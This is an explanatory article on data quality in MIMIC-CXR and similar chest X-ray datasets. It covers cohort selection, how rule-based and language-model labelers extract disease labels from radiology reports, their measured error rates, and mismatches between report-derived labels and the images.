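# Data quality, provenance and transparency problems in MIMIC-CXR and similar chest X-ray datasets

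## What is MIMIC-CXR?

MIMIC-CXR is a public collection of chest X-ray images and the radiologists' reports on them. It holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients, all taken at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2011 to 2016. Researchers at the hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled the collection, removed or altered information that could identify patients, and released it in 2019 on PhysioNet, an online repository of medical research data. Access is free, but users must first complete a course on research with human subjects and sign an agreement not to share the data. Computer scientists use it mainly to train and test models that recognise diseases in X-rays or write the reports.

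The hospital took these X-rays to treat patients, and nobody later reviewed all of them to record which diseases they show. Software instead extracted the disease labels from the radiology reports, and much of the trouble with the dataset comes from this labeling method.

### The image and the report

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray image, shows how much of an X-ray beam passes through each part of the chest. Air-filled lung lets most of the X-rays through and looks dark, while bone, the heart and fluid stop more of them and look pale. The image is flat, so structures at different depths, such as a rib, a blood vessel and a patch of infection, can overlap.

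A frontal chest X-ray is posteroanterior (PA) if the beam enters at the back and anteroposterior (AP) if it enters at the front. Patients usually stand for a PA view, with the detector against the chest. Staff mostly take AP views of people who are too ill to stand, often in bed with a portable machine. The heart looks larger in an AP view than in a PA view because it is farther from the detector. A lateral view is taken from the side and shows areas that the heart and diaphragm hide in a frontal view.

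About 67% of the images in MIMIC-CXR are frontal and 33% lateral, according to the counts in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). More than 99% of the images come from two types of examination, the PA and lateral pair (248,664 images) and the portable AP (126,292). The view alone is therefore a fair hint of how ill the patient was.

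A study is one examination, with its one or more images and its single report. The radiologist who writes the report has much more information than the images alone provide. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how radiologists at the Boston hospital work. They receive a short text giving the patient's underlying condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier imaging. Their workstations can show previous images next to the new one, and they can adjust the contrast. They dictate their reports, which speech recognition turns into text. A model that receives one image in a fixed format has no patient history, earlier images or contrast adjustment unless its developers supply them.

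Most reports have two main sections. The findings describe the image, and the impression briefly summarizes what matters most. An impression can be a single statement that there is no sign of acute disease in the heart or lungs. Templates keep the structure fairly regular, but radiologists can override them, and some reports have neither heading.

### Which patients are in it

MIMIC-CXR's creators first searched the hospital's records for patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then collected all chest X-rays taken of those patients in any part of the hospital during the same years.

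MIMIC-CXR covers people who had at least one emergency chest X-ray at one Boston hospital, and it also includes their other chest X-rays from that hospital. For example, if a woman had a routine X-ray before surgery in 2012 and another when she came to the emergency department with a cough in 2015, both are in the dataset, but the first is there only because of the second. The dataset therefore doesn't represent the caseload of the emergency department or the hospital, and it is even less representative of a screening programme, in which most people are well. It is easy to mistake it for a collection of emergency X-rays because the abstract of the dataset paper describes studies for patients "presenting to" the emergency department, and the paper on the JPG release refers to patients "admitted to the emergency department".

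Patients who returned often also count for more because they contribute more studies. The average is about 3.5 studies per patient, so a researcher who treats each of the 227,835 studies as a different person overstates the amount of evidence.

After this, the makers filtered very little. They removed a small number of images that showed other parts of the body, such as the pelvis, but kept those that were badly positioned, cropped or partly obscured, because they reasoned that a useful method has to handle the images hospitals actually produce. That seems right for a dataset meant to resemble practice, but it means some images don't show enough to support a label that their report supports.

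### Two releases under similar names

Researchers often use "MIMIC-CXR" to mean either of two things. The first is the source dataset. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) documents its current version, 2.1.0. The dataset contains the reports as plain text and the images as DICOM files, the format hospitals use, which stores recorded facts about the image (metadata) along with the pixels. It has no disease labels.

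The second release, MIMIC-CXR-JPG, was derived entirely from the first by the same group. Johnson, Lungren and colleagues (2024) explain in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* that DICOM is difficult for people outside radiology to use, and that nobody could compare results if every team converted the images and extracted labels in its own way. The release contains the images as compressed, contrast-adjusted JPG files, along with the labels, a table of metadata, and a recommended split into training, validation and test sets. It does not include the reports, so anyone who wants to check a label against its source needs both releases.

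The labels cover fourteen categories. Several come up constantly in this field:

- atelectasis, lung tissue that has partly collapsed
- cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart
- consolidation, air spaces filled with fluid or other material
- edema, fluid in the lung tissue
- pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall
- pneumothorax, air in that same space

The categories also include pneumonia, fracture, support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers), "No Finding", and a few vaguer ones such as "lung opacity". For each study and category, the value is 1 for present, 0 for absent, −1 for uncertain, or blank if the report did not mention the condition. Two programs, NegBio and the CheXpert labeler, each produced a full set of these labels by applying hand-written rules to the report text. Such programs are called labelers, and their outputs are called report-derived labels.

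The number of studies varies slightly between papers, mostly for harmless reasons. MIMIC-CXR has 227,835 studies, but MIMIC-CXR-JPG has labels for only 227,827 because eight reports had no text to label. Some papers still quote 371,920 images and 224,548 studies, the figures on the page for version 1.0.0, *MIMIC-CXR Database* (2019). That version has 5,190 fewer images than the current one, probably nearly all because the makers at first held back the test set, which has 5,159 images.

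### From a patient to a score

A model's score on MIMIC-CXR stands at the end of a chain:

patient → image → report → label → score

Errors can occur at each arrow, and those at one arrow are largely unrelated to those at the next. A sample report in the JPG paper is a good test case. The radiologist found the heart at the upper limit of normal and saw opacities (pale areas) at the base of both lungs that might be atelectasis, though infection was not excluded. The radiologist also noted a raised right diaphragm and mild congestion of the blood vessels, and wrote about fluid around the lung, "If any, there is a small right pleural effusion."

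The first arrow runs from the patient to the image. The X-ray could not show whether this patient had an infection. Disease is often invisible or ambiguous on a radiograph, and later steps cannot recover the missing information, however carefully they are done. The selection of patients and the choice of view also affect this step. The choice of view can give a model a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease.

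Radiologists decide what to mention in a report. A radiologist who knows the patient's history may name a disease that the image alone would not establish, so the image gets a positive label for a disease it doesn't show. They may also leave out an old scar because last week's report already covered it, which leaves a visible abnormality without a label.

The software then labels the report. In the sample, it reasonably marked atelectasis and pneumonia as uncertain, but it marked pleural effusion as present, although "if any" leaves open whether there was fluid at all. The raised diaphragm got no label because it doesn't fit any of the fourteen categories. By design, the labelers read only the impression when a report has one, as 83% do, so they miss anything the radiologist mentioned only in the findings.

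The last arrow represents scoring the model. Developers train a model on these labels and usually test it on other labels from the same software. If the model gives the sample image a low probability of effusion, its score drops, even though it may be right. Information can also leak from the test data into training, for example when images of the same patient end up in both.

De-identification blacks out parts of images and words in reports, conversion to JPG changes the pixels, and the metadata contain mistakes. Other groups then copy, merge and relabel the files, often keeping little record of what they did. Someone who downloads a later version of an image may have no way to tell which of these problems affect it.

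### How it compares with similar datasets

Most of the other well-known collections also took their labels from reports. For *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) gathered images of inpatients and outpatients made at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017, and wrote the labeler that MIMIC-CXR-JPG later used. Rather than rely on the labeler for evaluation, they had radiologists label the images directly, three for the 200 validation studies and five for the 500 test studies. ChestX-ray14, from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has only frontal images. For PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, people labeled the reports of more than 20,000 images by hand, and a neural network trained on those labeled the rest. It uses 297 categories, while the American datasets use fourteen. VinDr-CXR, which *VISION* (2024) traces to two hospitals in Hanoi, is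 by far the smallest of these datasets, and radiologists labeled all of its images by looking at them.

| Dataset | Hospital | Size | Source of labels | Reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Software reading reports | Yes, with credentialed access |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Software reading reports; radiologists for the small validation and test sets | Not at first; now in CheXpert Plus, after registration |
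| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Software reading reports | No |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante | 160,868 images, about 67,000 patients | People reading reports for part, a neural network for the rest | Yes, in Spanish |
| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital | 18,000 images | Radiologists looking at images | No |

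Sources differ on some of the details in this table. The PadChest patient count comes from *Advancements in Medical Radiology Through Multimodal Machine Learning*, but the MIMIC-CXR dataset paper gives it as 69,882. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review from October 2026, lists CheXpert as having no complete public reports, although *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) had already used the reports in CheXpert Plus.

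When a dataset's radiology reports are public, outsiders can read them to check whether the software labeled them correctly. ChestX-ray14's reports are not public, so critics can only judge its labels against the images.

The same labeler produces quite different label frequencies for MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, and the Stanford dataset. About a third of MIMIC-CXR studies are labeled "No Finding", against 9% at Stanford. Support devices appear in just under 30% of MIMIC-CXR studies and 56% of Stanford's, and pleural effusion in just under a quarter and 40%. Stanford's patients may have been sicker, with more of them inpatients, or radiologists at the two hospitals may write reports differently. The labels alone can't show which explanation is right. A model trained on one dataset and applied to the other may therefore face differences in both the patients and the way radiologists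 describe them.

MIMIC-CXR is no longer the largest collection by every measure. ReXGradient-160K, a newer American dataset with reports, covers more patients (109,487, according to *RadEval*, 2025). But MIMIC-CXR is still widely used. *The Current Landscape of Automatic Radiology Report Generation with Deep Learning* (Meléndez Rojas, Jamett Rojas et al., 2025) reviewed 89 studies published up to April 2025, and 59 of the studies it lists used MIMIC-CXR. Researchers also continue to derive new data from it, including the machine-generated reports and annotations made for *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), which are due to appear on PhysioNet. MIMIC-CXR's own PhysioNet page has had 11,673 registered visitors, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many of them read the documentation.

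### The measures

Suppose a model looks at 1,000 studies for pleural effusion. The labels against which its developers score it are the reference standard, and by that standard 100 of the studies show an effusion. The counts here are invented:

| | Effusion | No effusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the study | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

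Sensitivity is the share of studies with the condition that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of studies without the condition that it doesn't flag, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged studies that have the condition, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

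F1 combines those last two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.64) / (0.80 + 0.64) = 0.71

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a good F1 by flagging everything. F1 doesn't count the 855 correct negatives. Like positive predictive value, it depends on how common the condition is. If only 20 of the 1,000 studies had an effusion, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would give 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones. Positive predictive value would drop to 25% and F1 to 0.38.

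Researchers use the same arithmetic to grade labelers, but here a "case" is a mention of a condition in a report, and the reference standard is a person's reading of that report. A labeler with an F1 of 0.97 for pleural effusion is good at finding mentions of it in reports, but the score doesn't measure whether the patients had fluid in their chests.

Most models give each study a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a positive prediction. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen positive study scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Irvin and colleagues' models had an AUROC of about 0.93 for pleural effusion on their 200 radiologist-labeled studies. AUROC does not depend directly on how common the condition is, so it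 is useful for comparing datasets, but a model with a high AUROC can still have a poor positive predictive value when the condition is rare.

Kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels beyond what chance would give. In the table the model and the reference standard agree on 935 studies, or 93.5%. That sounds better than it is, because effusion is uncommon and two parties who both mostly answer "no" will agree a lot by accident. If the model had handed out its 125 alarms at random, the expected agreement would be:

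0.125 × 0.10 + 0.875 × 0.90 = 0.80

Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the actual agreement fills:

kappa = (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.675

A model that never flagged anything would agree with the reference standard on 90% of the studies and have a kappa of 0. Unlike sensitivity or F1, kappa does not require deciding which set of labels is correct, so it is the usual choice when two radiologists, or a radiologist and a labeler, disagree.

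## How often do the labels misread the reports?

The labels in MIMIC-CXR-JPG are mostly right about whether a report mentions a common condition such as pleural effusion, but much less reliable about how sure the radiologist was. The labels for "No Finding" and enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the middle of the chest, where the heart and large vessels lie) are unreliable even at the simpler task. In the original test, a radiologist checking the labels against the reports, without the images, rejected most of those the software had assigned in these two categories.

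### From text to label

The CheXpert labeler works in three stages, which Irvin and colleagues call extraction, classification and aggregation. In extraction, it searches the text for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled, including synonyms, spelling variants and abbreviations. For example, it counts "Ptx" as a mention of pneumothorax and "infection" as a mention of pneumonia.

In the classification step, the program labels each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It parses the sentence to find which words govern the mention, then applies hand-written rules in a fixed order: some of the uncertainty rules, then the negation rules, then the remaining uncertainty rules. The order matters for a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" because one negation rule treats whatever follows "exclude" as absent, so the program has to check for "cannot exclude" first. A mention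 that matches no rule counts as positive.

Aggregation reduces the mentions of each category to one value. The value is 1 if any mention is positive, −1 if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and 0 if all are negative.

Here is an invented report:

> Findings: The heart is enlarged. There is an old fracture of the right sixth rib.
>
> Impression: New opacity at the left base. This may represent atelectasis. Cannot exclude pneumonia. Small left pleural effusion. No right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.

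The report has an impression, so the software ignores the findings. By the published rules, it should classify the mentions as follows:

| Text | Category | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opacity at the left base | Lung opacity | Positive | No rule matches |
| may represent atelectasis | Atelectasis | Uncertain | "may" |
| Cannot exclude pneumonia | Pneumonia | Uncertain | "cannot exclude" |
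| Small left pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | Positive | No rule matches |
| No right pleural effusion | Pleural effusion | Negative | "no" |
| No pneumothorax | Pneumothorax | Negative | "no" |

Pleural effusion has one positive and one negative mention, so its label is 1. Lung opacity is also labeled 1, atelectasis and pneumonia are labeled −1, and pneumothorax is labeled 0. The labels for cardiomegaly and fracture are blank, although the radiologist recorded both.

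According to Johnson and colleagues, the software assigns "No Finding" only if every other category except support devices is negative or blank, and the text contains nothing from a further list of common abnormalities. Our invented patient doesn't get this label, but would have if the impression had read "No acute disease", despite having an enlarged heart and a healed rib fracture. One real report reads "Hyperinflation. No evidence of acute disease." Hyperinflation is on the further list, so it blocks "No Finding", but it isn't one of the fourteen categories, so the study has no label at all. CheXpert left 2,414 studies without any label.

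NegBio, the older of the two labelers, introduced the use of sentence grammar that CheXpert's rules build on (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2017). It normally uses a general medical text tool to find the conditions, but for MIMIC-CXR the dataset's makers gave it CheXpert's phrase list. The two sets of labels therefore differ mainly at the classification stage, and they disagree on no more than 2.6% of studies in any category. This agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because both labelers miss any phrase that isn't on the shared list. Peng and colleagues also reported that their rules missed double negatives such as "cannot exclude" and that the grammar parser struggled with phrases that have no verb, which radiologists often write.

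### What the impression leaves out

The software used only the impression to label the 83.2% of reports that have one. It used the findings for another 12.2% and the last section of the report for nearly all the rest. The release page gives 82.4% instead of 83.2%, from a slightly larger count of reports.

The conditions missed because they appear only in the findings are unlikely to be a random sample. In a short summary, radiologists are probably most likely to leave out things that are old, minor or expected, such as a healed fracture, a pacemaker or an enlarged heart that hasn't changed since last year.

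*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) reproduces the report of a patient with lymphoma. The findings describe an implanted port and a bulky, abnormal mediastinum, but the full impression is "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The labelling software had only the impression, so it could not label the port or the mediastinum. It also misread the impression, since Rafferty and colleagues report that the study has a positive label for pneumonia.

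### The test on 687 reports

The dataset's makers tested both labelers on 687 reports that one radiologist, with eight years' experience, had labeled by hand. Johnson and colleagues scored separately how well the programs detected a mention of any kind, a negation and an expression of uncertainty. Irvin and colleagues had already run a similar test on 1,000 reports from their own hospital, which two radiologists labeled, settling their disagreements by discussion. CheXpert's F1 scores in the two tests were:

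| Category | Any mention, Stanford | Any mention, Boston | Uncertainty, Stanford | Uncertainty, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.707 | 0.511 |
| Pneumothorax | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.762 | 0.167 |
| Pneumonia | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.817 | 0.473 |
| Atelectasis | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.936 | 0.400 |
| Consolidation | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.214 |
| Edema | 0.993 | 0.888 | 0.796 | 0.207 |
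| Cardiomegaly | 0.973 | 0.859 | 0.727 | none found |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.935 | 0.462 | 0.854 | 0.069 |
| No Finding | 0.769 | 0.531 | – | – |

The labeler's phrase list mostly worked on the Boston reports, but its rules for uncertainty did not. Stanford developed the labeler on its own reports, and radiologists in Boston presumably express uncertainty differently. The use of different annotators may also explain part of the difference in performance, and some of the Boston figures are based on very few cases (only one for enlarged cardiomediastinum).

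CheXpert was much better than NegBio, the older NIH method, at identifying uncertainty in the Stanford reports. On the Boston reports, NegBio did better in most categories, scoring 0.507 against CheXpert's 0.473 for pneumonia and 0.375 against 0.167 for pneumothorax. Both methods scored poorly, but these results give no reason to prefer the CheXpert file for a study that depends on the uncertain labels.

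CheXpert marked pneumonia as uncertain in about 86 of the 687 reports, and the radiologist agreed in 35 of them. It marked edema as uncertain in 48 reports, and the radiologist agreed in 6. CheXpert missed all 14 reports with real uncertainty about the size of the heart.

CheXpert's negation scores are much better, such as 0.918 for pneumothorax. But radiologists mention pneumothorax mainly to rule it out, so missing even a small share of negations can make many of the positive labels false. Of the 226 reports that mention it, the radiologist marked 179 as negative and 8 as uncertain, leaving 39 positive. CheXpert missed 16 of the 179 negations. Its other scores imply that it left at most one of those 16 blank and labeled at most three uncertain, so it labeled at least 12 positive. Since at most 39 positive labels were correct, at least 12 in 51, or 24%, of the positive pneumothorax labels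 on these reports were false. Negative pneumothorax labels outnumber positive ones by about the same ratio in the whole dataset (42,335 to 9,317), so the problem is probably not limited to the test reports.

The score for "No Finding" is harder to interpret because the radiologist and the software followed different rules. The software gave this label to 26 of the 30 reports that the radiologist had labeled "No Finding", but also to about 42 others. The annotation guidelines allowed the label only if the impression mentioned no abnormality, even outside the fourteen categories, whereas the software detects only phrases on its lists. Some of the 42 therefore aren't misreadings, but the published scores don't separate them from real misreadings.

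The choice of test reports also lowers this score. Johnson and colleagues selected them so that every condition would appear often enough to test, which left only 4% with no findings. In the full dataset, a third of studies carry the "No Finding" label. If 30% of reports had no findings and the software made errors at the same rates, the share of "No Finding" labels that are correct would rise from 38% to about 85%. This estimate is rough because ordinary abnormal reports may be easier or harder to label than those in the test, but the F1 of 0.531 probably understates the label's reliability.

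### Phrases that defeat the rules

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, went through reports from the same test set and collected phrases that CheXpert had misread:

| Phrase | Category | CheXpert's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart is mildly enlarged" | Cardiomegaly | Blank | Present |
| "Heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" | Cardiomegaly | Present | Absent |
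| "pneumonia is completely resolved" | Pneumonia | Present | Absent |
| "Interval removal of PICC lines" | Support devices | Present | Absent |
| "No findings concerning for pulmonary edema or pneumonia" | Edema | Uncertain | Absent |
| "could well reflect regions of consolidation" | Consolidation | Present | Uncertain |

The labeler misses "Heart is mildly enlarged" because its phrase list included "the heart" and "heart size" but not "heart" by itself. It misses misspellings such as "cariomegaly" for the same reason. Most of the other errors wrongly mark a finding as "present", which is the default when no rule matches the report's wording for negation or uncertainty.

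Rafferty and colleagues had two radiologists review 120 MIMIC-CXR images, and checked the report wherever either radiologist rejected the label. The report supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8 and neither in 5. (These add up to 74, but the paper gives the number of images as 71.) At face value, about half of the labels in the sample contradicted their own reports, which is far worse than the 687-report test would suggest. I would not put much weight on that figure, because the sample has 20 images for each of six labels, and one of the six, "Lung Cancer", isn't a CheXpert category, so some of the errors may come from converting the labels. The result does suggest that much of the disagreement between radiologists and labels comes from misreading the reports.

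### Uncertain and blank labels

MIMIC-CXR-JPG labels 15,769 studies as positive for pneumonia and 17,789 as uncertain. Counting the uncertain studies as positive instead of negative raises the number of cases to 33,558 and the share of studies with pneumonia from 6.9% to 14.7%. The same choice adds 45% to the cases of edema, 22% to atelectasis and 9% to pneumothorax. Pneumonia has so many uncertain labels because a radiologist can see an opacity but often can't tell from the image whether infection caused it.

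The value −1 is also used both when the radiologist expresses doubt and when the report compares the image with an earlier one without giving the earlier result, as in "The cardiac contours are stable." A reader can't tell from that sentence whether the heart is normal or enlarged, though the radiologist probably knew.

Irvin and colleagues tried five ways of training on uncertain labels: leaving them out, treating them as negative, treating them as positive, replacing them with the predictions of a model trained on the other labels, and making "uncertain" its own class. They compared the results on the 200 Stanford studies that radiologists had labeled from the images. For atelectasis, treating uncertain labels as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for treating them as negative. For consolidation, treating them as negative did better, with 0.932 compared with 0.899. With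 only 200 studies, the confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is shaky, but there is no sign that one policy suits every condition.

Researchers still treat uncertain mentions of disease in opposite ways. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* groups uncertain mentions in the Stanford data with the negative ones and calls this established practice. *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to label MIMIC-CXR reports and instructs it to count "possible", "likely" and "cannot exclude" as diseased. Papers can therefore differ on which patients they count as having a disease.

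Blank labels raise a similar problem, though papers discuss it less. Only 937 MIMIC-CXR studies have an explicit negative label for atelectasis, against 45,088 positive ones, so getting a reasonable number of negative examples requires counting blanks as negatives. Irvin and colleagues evidently did this at Stanford, since their table lists 69% of training studies as negative for atelectasis, while Smit and colleagues found explicit negatives in 0.5% of nearly the same reports and blanks in 68%. Treating a blank as negative is usually harmless because radiologists tend to mention atelectasis when they see it, but it fails for anything they described only in the findings section.

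### The Med-PaLM 2 review

A later review by Park, Sayres and colleagues (2025), *Application of Med-PaLM 2 in the refinement of MIMIC-CXR labels*, produced a much worse figure. They used Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model, to look for labels that might be wrong. They searched the reports for keywords such as "pneumonia" or "endotracheal tube", then asked the model whether the patient had the condition, using two differently worded prompts. A "yes" to either prompt counted as a positive label. They selected 1,378 of the cases where the model's answer conflicted with CheXpert's label, and three radiologists read the reports to settle them.

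CheXpert was right in 19% of these disagreements and Med-PaLM 2 in 66%. Both were wrong in the remaining 15%, often because the correct answer was "uncertain" and Med-PaLM 2 could only answer yes or no. The results varied widely by condition. CheXpert was right in none of the 147 disagreements over cardiomegaly and 2 of the 142 over support devices. The two did about equally well on pneumonia, where CheXpert was right in 110 cases and Med-PaLM 2 in 130. CheXpert did better on consolidation, where it was right in 36 cases and Med-PaLM 2 in 14.

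The 19% covers only the 1,378 disagreements reviewed, so it doesn't measure CheXpert's overall accuracy. CheXpert could be wrong in most of these disagreements and still get most labels right. The review excluded every label on which the two programs agreed, about half of those compared. It also excluded reports without the keywords, where a blank label is easy to get right. The team chose which disagreements to review with the aim of finding positive cases, so the 1,378 don't represent all disagreements.

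Park and colleagues also note that CheXpert agrees with the radiologist's labels on the 687 reports more than 90% of the time for most conditions. That figure overstates how well CheXpert reads the reports. Most reports don't mention most conditions, so about three quarters of the possible labels are blank, and each one CheXpert also leaves blank counts as agreement.

The radiologist's labels became public in version 2.1.0 of MIMIC-CXR-JPG, and 263 of them concern the same report and condition as a label in the Med-PaLM 2 review. Radiologists produced both sets, but the labels agree in fewer than half of these cases. In 87% of the disagreements, the 2.1.0 radiologist had left the label blank. Park and colleagues point to the difference in procedure, since their three readers had to choose one of four answers for a named condition, with no default. A reader can more easily overlook a condition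 when filling in a form with fourteen boxes than when answering a question about it.

The two sets may also differ because they were labeled from different text. The 2.1.0 guidelines define "No Finding" by what the impression mentions, which suggests that the radiologist labeled the impression, while Med-PaLM 2 and the three readers worked from the report text. An enlarged heart described only in the findings would then be blank in one set and positive in the other, even if neither reader made a mistake. This would also help explain why CheXpert was judged wrong in almost every disagreement over hearts and devices. Park and colleagues suggest combining the two sets to get more human-verified labels, but that would mix two labeling conventions.

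### Newer labelers

Smit and colleagues collected CheXpert's mistakes to show that a neural network could avoid them. Their labeler, CheXbert, is based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They first trained it to imitate CheXpert on Stanford reports, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 reports labeled by radiologists, adding paraphrases made by translating the reports into German and back. On the 687 Boston reports, CheXbert's average F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for CheXpert. A second radiologist, scored against the first, reached 0.805. F1 improved most for pneumonia, by 0.151. Overall, CheXbert got 131 more labels right out of about 9,600, a smaller improvement than the F1 scores suggest.

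Later papers used the same reports and often the same programs, but their scores don't line up:

| Test on the 687 reports | CheXpert | CheXbert | New labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues, average over present, absent and uncertain | 0.743 | 0.798 | – |
| Abdullah and Kim, average over all certainty levels | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 |
| Yu and colleagues, conditions marked present | 0.836 | 0.881 | 0.842 |
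| Yu and colleagues, present, absent and uncertain weighted equally | 0.782 | 0.948 | 0.898 |

The CheXpert column covers the same software in every row, so the spread from 0.743 to 0.886 comes from the scoring, and results can only be usefully compared within a row. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, trained a small language model with about half a billion parameters and found no significant difference between it and CheXbert. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ChestPheNoT*, trained models of up to 3 billion parameters that also quote the sentence supporting each label, which makes mistakes easier to find. They used 685 of the reports, leaving out two whose identifiers match no study in the dataset. CheXbert still scored higher than their models.

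CheXbert no longer led on another set of 350 MIMIC-CXR reports, which people had labeled under a different scheme. Yu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.813 for their largest model, 0.801 for CheXbert and 0.709 for CheXpert, and the difference between the first two was within the margin of error. *Enhancing chest X-ray datasets with privacy-preserving large language models* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) supplied the labels for this set. It also presents a labeler, MAPLEZ, which prompts a large language model with a series of short questions and gives "stable" a separate value from "uncertain". Across eight conditions and five test sets, MAPLEZ's average F1 was 3.6 percentage points higher than that of competing labelers.

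Much of this work uses models that are small by 2026 standards, partly because MIMIC-CXR's data use agreement restricts sending reports to outside services. Small models need training for the task. Without it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.690 on the 685 reports, well below the old rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size on labels from GPT-4o and tested it on 100 hand-labeled MIMIC-CXR reports. Its F1 was above 0.95 for edema, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion, but 0.60 for both pneumonia and lung opacity. Only five of the reports had pneumonia, so the pneumonia score is imprecise. Stronger models may do better. In Yamagishi's *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 on 72 of 97 disputed labels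 from chest CT reports, though disputed labels are again not representative of all labels.

Every system whose results Yu and colleagues broke down by certainty did worst on uncertain findings. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o's labels for reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb were at least 98% accurate, but it also had trouble with uncertainty and found only some of the uncertain cases.

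People also have difficulty labeling uncertainty. The two annotators in the study by Wei and colleagues agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.88, and their remaining disagreements were mostly about uncertain labels or things one of them had overlooked. The tables in the original validation add up to 157 uncertain labels in the standard test set, while Yu and colleagues count 316, so the labels released in 2024 may not be exactly the ones the dataset's makers used in 2019.

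## Do the labels match the images?

The labels often don't match the images, even when the labeler has read the report correctly. Radiologists who see only the image and radiologists who read only the report agree moderately well about pleural effusion, but they agree little more than chance would predict about consolidation in MIMIC-CXR. In the most detailed recent comparison, the same radiologists labeled both the images and the reports, so a difference in skill can't explain the disagreement.

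### Why a correct label can be wrong for the image

In *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), a radiologist uses the image, the report and both sets of labels to explain mismatches between image labels and report labels among 500 Stanford studies. One X-ray from intensive care shows an enlarged heart, but the report's impression mentions only an opacity at the base of the left lung. Patients in intensive care have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. In another study, the enlarged heart appears in the report's findings but not in its impression, the only section the person labeling the report could see.

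A report can also mention a condition because it appeared in an earlier image. One impression notes "decreased pulmonary edema", which makes the label positive, but radiologists who looked at that image alone saw no edema. The radiologist who wrote the report could compare the image with an earlier one and kept the diagnosis. Phrases such as "trace residual" and "nearly resolved" have the same effect. Sometimes the report is wrong, as when one omitted an effusion that the image readers saw.

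Labels can also miss disease when a report only compares the X-ray with an earlier one. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* points out that a radiologist may describe an abnormal X-ray as showing "no interval change", meaning it looks the same as last time, and that software may then file it under "no findings". Under the published rules of MIMIC-CXR-JPG, an impression that said only "no interval change" would get the label "No Finding" because it names no abnormality.

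Radiologists probably omit fewer findings when they have to fill in a fixed list. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, published in 2026, uses itemized, graded reports instead of free text for intensive care.

Labels can also fail to match an image because each report covers a whole study, and every image in the study gets the same labels. MIMIC-CXR-JPG has about 1.7 images for each set of labels. A small effusion often shows on the lateral view before it shows on the frontal one. If the radiologist reports it, the frontal image is labeled positive too, and training a model only on frontal images then teaches it to find fluid that may not be visible.

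### The first measurements

The Australian researcher Luke Oakden-Rayner, an early critic of such labels, examined ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed a sample of 700 images, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. Oakden-Rayner's *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) found that the labels' positive predictive values, when checked against the images, were mostly 10% to 30% lower than those in the dataset's documentation. Most of the images labeled "emphysema", normally a disease of damaged and overinflated lungs, showed subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin.

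The labeling software appears to have made the emphysema mistake by misinterpreting a word with two meanings. Without the reports, nobody outside the hospital can tell whether most of the other errors came from the software or from the radiologists.

The 500 Stanford studies allow a cleaner comparison because people produced both sets of labels. Five radiologists labeled each image without the report, and the majority vote set the label. A radiologist labeled the impressions without the images. Jain and colleagues counted a condition that the impression didn't mention as absent. They calculated kappa twice, counting every uncertain label once as a disagreement and once as an agreement.

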